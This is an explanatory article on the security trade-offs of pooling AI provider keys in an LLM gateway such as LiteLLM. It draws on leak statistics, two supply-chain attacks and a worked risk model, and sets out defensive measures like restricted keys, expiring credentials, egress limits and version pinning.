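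GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 secrets for AI services that developers leaked in public code on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. About 113,000 were DeepSeek keys. Part of the increase may come from better detection, because GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI secrets that year.

Beginners probably caused a lot of these leaks. According to GitGuardian's *AI secrets spread fast*, 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 had never published code there before. A company with experienced engineers should have fewer leaks, but even security specialists sometimes expose credentials. In May 2026 Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had exposed credentials for several powerful government cloud accounts in a public GitHub repository.

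GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, probably because developers are less careful when they think no outsider will see the code.

A gateway helps first by reducing the number of copies of the provider key. In late 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2 attack spread through poisoned JavaScript packages and collected secrets from machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of those machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the caches of programming tools. A developer who uses a gateway has a virtual key in those places, while the provider key stays on the gateway.

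A gateway also makes keys easier to cancel. GitGuardian retested a set of leaked secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. Many owners leave a leaked key active because they have copied it into so many programs that cancelling it might break something. The administrator of a gateway can replace a provider key in one place without changing any application, or block one application's virtual key without affecting the others. The administrator can also use the gateway's records to see which applications depend on a key.

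### The case against pooling

The features that make a gateway convenient for its administrator also make it useful to a thief. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* states the objection directly: "Your LLM gateway is your blast radius." Mozilla.ai, which published the post, invites readers to switch to its rival product, any-llm. Switching wouldn't remove the problem, since any gateway that pools keys has to hold them.

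Attackers also have more to gain from studying a popular gateway. In March, Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments, so an attacker who learns how LiteLLM stores keys can use that knowledge against thousands of companies.

A single flaw at Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers for other developers, put the keys of thousands of customers at risk. GitGuardian's researchers found that the way Smithery built those servers exposed a token with far too many permissions. The token would have let an attacker run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and collect the customers' keys. The researchers reported the flaw to Smithery, and GitGuardian doesn't describe any theft, but customers couldn't have prevented one by securing their own machines.

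Gateways don't stop people from leaking keys, either. Keys for OpenRouter, a hosted router, were the fastest-growing kind of leaked secret in GitGuardian's 2025 data. One such key can give access to models from dozens of providers. Some of the growth reflects OpenRouter's popularity, but the leaks still mean that the virtual keys in the next example can't be treated as harmless.

### A worked example

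Suppose a company has 30 applications that each use four providers. If every application has its own key for each provider, the company has 120 scattered keys. Each key provides one link, meaning one application's access to one provider. The probabilities in this example are invented.

If each key has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

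1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

A leak is likely, but it's usually small. On average the company exposes 120 × 0.01 = 1.2 links a year.

Suppose the company moves its keys into a gateway that has a 2% chance of a break-in each year. A break-in exposes all 120 links, so break-ins expose an average of 120 × 0.02 = 2.4 links a year. The 30 applications also have virtual keys. If these leak as often as the old keys did, and each one opens all four providers, they expose another 30 × 0.01 × 4 = 1.2 links a year. The total is 3.6, three times the figure for scattered keys, even though the chance of any incident has fallen to about 28%.

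The company can restrict each virtual key to one provider, so that a leaked key exposes one link instead of four. It can also protect the gateway well enough to cut the yearly chance of a break-in from, say, 2% to 0.5%.

| Arrangement | Chance of any incident in a year | Average links exposed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 120 scattered keys | 70% | 1.2 |
| Gateway with a 2% risk, unrestricted virtual keys | 28% | 3.6 |
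| Gateway with a 2% risk, virtual keys for one provider each | 28% | 2.7 |
| Gateway with a 0.5% risk, virtual keys for one provider each | 26% | 0.9 |

Only the last arrangement exposes fewer links than the scattered keys, and the comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because an application that can work with one provider would also need only one scattered key. Thirty scattered keys would expose 0.3 links a year.

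The same sums work for any company. With *n* applications, *m* providers, a chance *p* that a key leaks, a chance *g* of a break-in at the gateway, and virtual keys that each open *k* providers, the average number of exposed links is

scattered keys: *nmp*

gateway: *nmg* + *nkp*

If virtual keys give as much access as the old keys did (*k* = *m*), the gateway's total is *nm*(*g* + *p*), which is always larger than *nmp*. On this measure, protecting the gateway well isn't enough to make pooling safer. Its virtual keys also have to leak less often than provider keys, or be less useful to whoever finds them. If the gateway is on a private network, a stranger who finds a virtual key on GitHub can't use it, so the *p* term in the gateway's total almost disappears. Pooling then exposes fewer links whenever *g* is smaller than *p*, that is, when a break-in at the gateway is less likely than the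 leak of any one scattered key. That is hard to achieve for a server that several teams depend on and many people can reach.

Counting links leaves out the gateway's main advantage, which is that the company can cancel exposed credentials faster. Suppose a leaked scattered key keeps working for 200 days because nobody notices or dares to cancel it. The company then has 1.2 × 200 = 240 link-days of exposure a year. If it can cancel everything connected with the unrestricted gateway within 10 days, it has only 3.6 × 10 = 36 link-days. The gateway loses this advantage if cancelling takes more than about 67 days, and LiteLLM left the exposed master key of its own agent platform working for 136 days.

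Link-days are a reasonable measure of the harm from LLMjacking, because the bill grows every day, but they understate the harm from a thief who needs only a few minutes to copy a company's files.

### Why leaks aren't independent

The 70% figure is calculated as if each key leaks separately, but real keys often leak together. About 30% of the machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 data held more than 10 secrets, and 5% held more than 100. Most of these machines, 59%, were build machines that many projects may share.

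In the extreme case, the company's 120 "scattered" keys might all be in one settings file that has a 1% chance of leaking each year. The average is still 1.2 leaked keys a year, but the chance of an incident falls from 70% to 1%, and that incident exposes all 120 keys. The company then already has the main weakness of a gateway, without a gateway's records or its ability to cancel keys easily.

Shared software has the same effect. If all 30 applications use LiteLLM as a library and install its newest version, one poisoned release can steal keys from all of them. In March, pooling keys in a gateway was the safer choice for many companies, because the poisoned packages reached developers' computers and build machines while the official gateway image was safe.

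A gateway can also reduce the amount of outside software with access to the keys. In May 2026, Aikido Security discovered an attack that had poisoned more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the model developer Mistral's. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install Mistral's package. An application that used Mistral through a LiteLLM gateway wouldn't have needed the package either.

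Safeguards can fail together, too. On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Two days later, Jensen and Wang described an intruder who could switch off most of those controls with a single token from the owner's account. The two approvals for the release weren't independent either. Jensen and Wang found that the intruder had taken both engineers' tokens from secrets available to the build system, so whoever got one was likely to get the other. If each token had a 1% chance of theft and the thefts were unrelated, an intruder would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting both.

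LiteLLM had known that its build system held too many secrets. *April townhall updates*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, listed four goals for the rebuilt system, including limits on what each package could access and fewer sensitive settings. Six months later, an intruder in the system still obtained the credentials of two people who could publish a release.

### Which separations would have helped against the LiteLLM attacks?

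Companies can limit the damage by separating the keys, machines and records that a basic gateway keeps together. Enclaves and signed answers mainly protect traffic, so stored keys must get most of their protection from the measures below. The two attacks on LiteLLM are a useful test of these measures.

| Separation | Would it have helped in March? | Would it have helped in October? |
|---|---|---|
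| Restricted virtual keys | Yes, on developers' machines | Yes, on developers' machines; hardly on a gateway |
| Outside secret store | Partly | Partly |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes | Partly |
| Separate gateways | Hardly | Only if they updated at different times |
| Private network | Only with limits on outgoing traffic | Only with limits on outgoing traffic |
| Exact versions | Yes | Yes |
| Signed versions | LiteLLM didn't sign its images yet | No |
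| Logs in another account | As evidence only | As evidence only |

### Restricting keys

An administrator can restrict a LiteLLM virtual key to certain models, give it a budget and set an expiry date. When several departments share an agent, LiteLLM can also apply the permissions and budget of whoever made the request.

These limits can have gaps. According to LiteLLM's release notes, before *v1.94.0* a person's own budget did not apply when they called a model through a team's key. Companies that relied on personal budgets may therefore have had less protection than they thought. The personal budget now applies to these calls by default, but an administrator can restore the old behaviour.

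In both attacks, a restricted virtual key stolen from a developer's laptop would have done much less damage than a stolen provider key. Using restricted virtual keys would have made little difference on a gateway that installed the October release, because the malware there took the provider keys themselves, which a thief can use directly to bypass the gateway's limits.

The company therefore needs limits at the provider as well. OpenAI lets customers divide an account into projects, each with its own keys, and restrict what each key can do. Anthropic offers separate workspaces, each with its own keys and spending limits. A company could give its gateway one key for a customer-service project and another for research, each with a limit close to normal use. These limits still work after a break-in because the intruder doesn't control the provider's servers.

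### Keeping keys in an outside store

An outside secret store releases a key only to programs with permission and records each release. Keeping the provider keys there instead of in the gateway's database would have removed one of the October malware's targets. But the malware ran on the gateway's machine and also took its settings and cloud credentials, which might have been enough to open the store. A store would help most if the gateway could fetch only the few keys it needed and unusual requests set off an alarm.

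Tool credentials need the same care. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them still worked when it checked. It blames this partly on the setup guides of popular MCP tools, which tell developers to put the key directly in the file. It recommends using a secret store and having the program that uses a tool keep the credential and supply it when needed.

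LiteLLM's version 1.94.0 added an option of this second kind, called "MCP Client-Held Credentials". It keeps tool tokens on the client, which may be a developer's laptop, instead of among the gateway's stored secrets. The March malware searched that kind of machine. Client-held tokens therefore suit companies that trust their laptops more than their gateway, though few are likely to be sure that their laptops are safer.

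A secrets store also can't protect copies made elsewhere. GitGuardian found that 28% of the incidents it studied began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. Only 4% involved a secret that appeared both in code and in one of these tools. GitGuardian thinks many companies use a store to keep secrets out of their code, but their staff still paste the same kinds of secret into messages when something breaks.

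### Credentials that expire

An ordinary provider key works until someone cancels it, but a short-lived credential expires automatically, often within an hour, and the program using it must prove its identity again to get another.

The large clouds have the best support for replacing stored keys with temporary credentials. A gateway on an Amazon machine can call Bedrock, Amazon's model service, with temporary credentials from the machine's role. Microsoft and Google have equivalents. Since the clouds also host models from outside developers, including Anthropic's Claude, a company can use some closed models without storing a permanent key for them.

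Some of the secrets in the files stolen in March still worked when the files attracted attention in August. Credentials that expired after an hour or a day would have been useless long before then.

The October evidence is more mixed. Someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials at about 16:10 UTC, so any one-hour credential the attacker had copied before 15:10 would have expired. But Cornelißen reports that the malware also requested the temporary credentials of the cloud machine it was running on. On Amazon's cloud, these usually last about six hours, so some that the attacker took in the morning could still have worked that afternoon.

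The malware also installed a back door, which the attacker might have used to steal new credentials as the old ones expired. Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen copy, but they help much less if the attacker still has access to the machine.

Another rule can limit the use of stolen credentials that haven't expired. Amazon lets customers reject a role's credentials when a request comes from outside their own network, and Anthropic says it does something similar for sensitive operations. With this rule, the attacker could have tested the stolen credentials only from inside a victim's network.

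### Separate gateways and private networks

A company can run one gateway for each team, or keep a separate one for its most sensitive work. Suppose the company in the worked example replaces its gateway with three, each serving 10 applications and having a 2% chance of a break-in. The average number of links exposed through break-ins is still 3 × 0.02 × 40 = 2.4. The chance of at least one break-in rises from 2% to almost 6%, but each break-in exposes 40 links instead of 120.

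Running three separate gateways instead of one is usually a good trade, because a company can survive several small incidents more easily than one that stops every application. It works only if each gateway has its own provider keys, master key and cloud permissions. If they share one OpenAI key, a thief can get it by breaking into any of them. Dividing a single gateway into teams is cheaper but gives much weaker protection, since all the teams' credentials stay in the same database.

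This arithmetic works only if the gateways' risks are independent. In an attack like October's they aren't, because three gateways that automatically install the newest image will all install the same poisoned one. Updating the least important gateway first, and the others at least a day later, would have exposed only the first.

A private network keeps strangers from reaching a gateway. Large cloud providers sell private connections from a customer's network to the models they host, so requests from both the applications and the gateway can stay off the open internet. This would protect a company from most people who search for exposed gateways. It might have helped LiteLLM, since an intruder with the exposed master key would have needed another way to reach the agent platform.

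The victims installed both poisoned releases themselves, so stopping the theft would have required limits on outgoing traffic. Both releases sent the stolen data to web addresses that looked like LiteLLM's, which someone skimming network records might easily have overlooked. A gateway that could contact only its model providers, tools and logging service could not have sent data to those addresses.

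Such a list is easier to maintain for a gateway than for a developer's laptop, because a gateway normally contacts the same few services every day. This is one practical argument for pooling. The list would have stopped these two releases, but a careful attacker could still try to send the data through a permitted service.

### Exact versions, signatures and waiting

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends installing an exact version of each package and checking its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It also recommends a private mirror, a company's own copy of the public package library, limited to approved versions.

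Pinning software to exact versions protected people in both attacks. In March, it kept the official Docker image safe. In October, the image itself was poisoned, but a gateway that stayed on an earlier version was safe.

Docker image labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" move to a new image with each suitable release, which is how they delivered the October malware. A company can avoid this by requesting an image by its fingerprint instead, because a fingerprint always identifies the same image.

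Signatures helped much less than people had hoped. After the March attack, Mozilla.ai and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* both recommended Trusted Publishing, PyPI's alternative to stored publishing tokens. FutureSearch wrote that it would have prevented the attack, and Mozilla.ai wrote that it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". Both were right about stolen publishing tokens, but FutureSearch also noted that an attacker would then have to take over the pipeline, which the October intruder did.

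The simplest protection might have been to install new releases only after they had been public for two days. PyPI blocked the March versions after 46 minutes, according to FutureSearch, and the October version after 104 minutes, so a company that waited would have avoided both. Some package installers can apply such a delay automatically.

Delaying updates helps only if somebody else finds the problem first. Mozilla.ai reports that people noticed the March malware quickly because a bug in it crashed a machine, and that it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. Waiting also leaves known flaws open longer, and attackers began using one LiteLLM flaw within days of its publication. A sensible policy would be to delay ordinary releases but let an engineer approve an urgent security fix after comparing the published package with its source code. That comparison would have exposed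 the March release, whose harmful code wasn't in LiteLLM's public repository.

Paying customers had some advantages. LiteLLM's private enterprise release was unaffected in October, and its hosted service got the fix for a serious login flaw before LiteLLM announced the flaw publicly. Customers of both still have to trust LiteLLM's systems, but they avoid the public registries that delivered the malware in both attacks.

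### Keeping logs in another account

A company can send its gateway's logs to a cloud account with separate administrators and credentials, and let the gateway add records but not change or delete them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer storage that prevents even administrators from deleting a file until a chosen date.

This would have helped a victim work out afterwards which keys the gateway had held and what had used them, though it wouldn't have prevented either theft. LiteLLM would have benefited from something similar for its own build system, where the October intruder deleted records within minutes.

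Copying logs to another system can also copy the secrets in them. In March 2026, six days before the first poisoned release, LiteLLM reported a bug that affected some custom guardrails, the programs that check prompts and answers. If a guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could save the caller's credentials in plain text along with the guardrail's result. Administrators could then read the credentials in the gateway's spending logs, and anyone with access to the connected monitoring system could read them there. LiteLLM doesn't know how long the bug had existed.

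If a company with this bug had also sent its logs to a separate account, its keys would have been in two places instead of one, and storage that blocks deletion would have preserved the copies in that account. Deployers can address this by removing credentials from each record before it leaves the gateway and canceling any key that still reaches the logs.

### What companies actually use

A product's manual shows which measures are available, but companies may not have adopted them. PayPal's gateway has a separate secret store and personal spending caps, which shows that some of these measures are practical at a large scale. But PayPal has far more engineers than most companies that install a free gateway, so its example is weak evidence of how common the measures are.

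FutureSearch measured how many software packages had locked LiteLLM to a specific version before the March attack. It found 2,337 packages on PyPI that required LiteLLM and checked whether each one's version rules would have allowed the poisoned versions.

| Rule for choosing a LiteLLM version | Packages | Allowed the poisoned versions? |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| An upper limit that was too high | 383 | Yes |
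| No rule | 283 | Yes |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |
| An upper limit low enough to exclude them | 74 | No |

In total, 88% of the packages would have accepted the malware. Publishers often leave the versions of a package's components open on purpose, because strict rules can conflict with those of other packages. A company that installs the package can still protect itself with a lock file, which records the exact version of every component and keeps those versions in use until someone updates the file. FutureSearch counted published packages, so its figures don't show what share of companies were unprotected or how many running gateways had fixed their versions.

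The evidence on expiring credentials is discouraging. GitGuardian sells software that tracks companies' secrets and flags bad practice. Of the problems it flagged, 60.4% were secrets still in use long after they were due for replacement, and 15.6% were duplicates. These figures don't show what share of all secrets were too old. But GitGuardian's customers have a tool for managing secrets, so companies without one may well do worse.

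Many owners don't keep their gateways on a private network. Shriki and other researchers at Wiz found roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet, though their scan doesn't show what share of all owners go without a private network.

Download counts suggest that habits may have improved after the March attack. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two poisoned versions in 46 minutes in March. At LiteLLM's average rate at the time, downloads of all versions would have totaled about 101,000 in that period, so nearly half were poisoned, compared with about one in five in October. More companies may have pinned their versions between the two attacks, but LiteLLM's total downloads may also have changed, and automatic copying by mirrors and security companies affects both counts.
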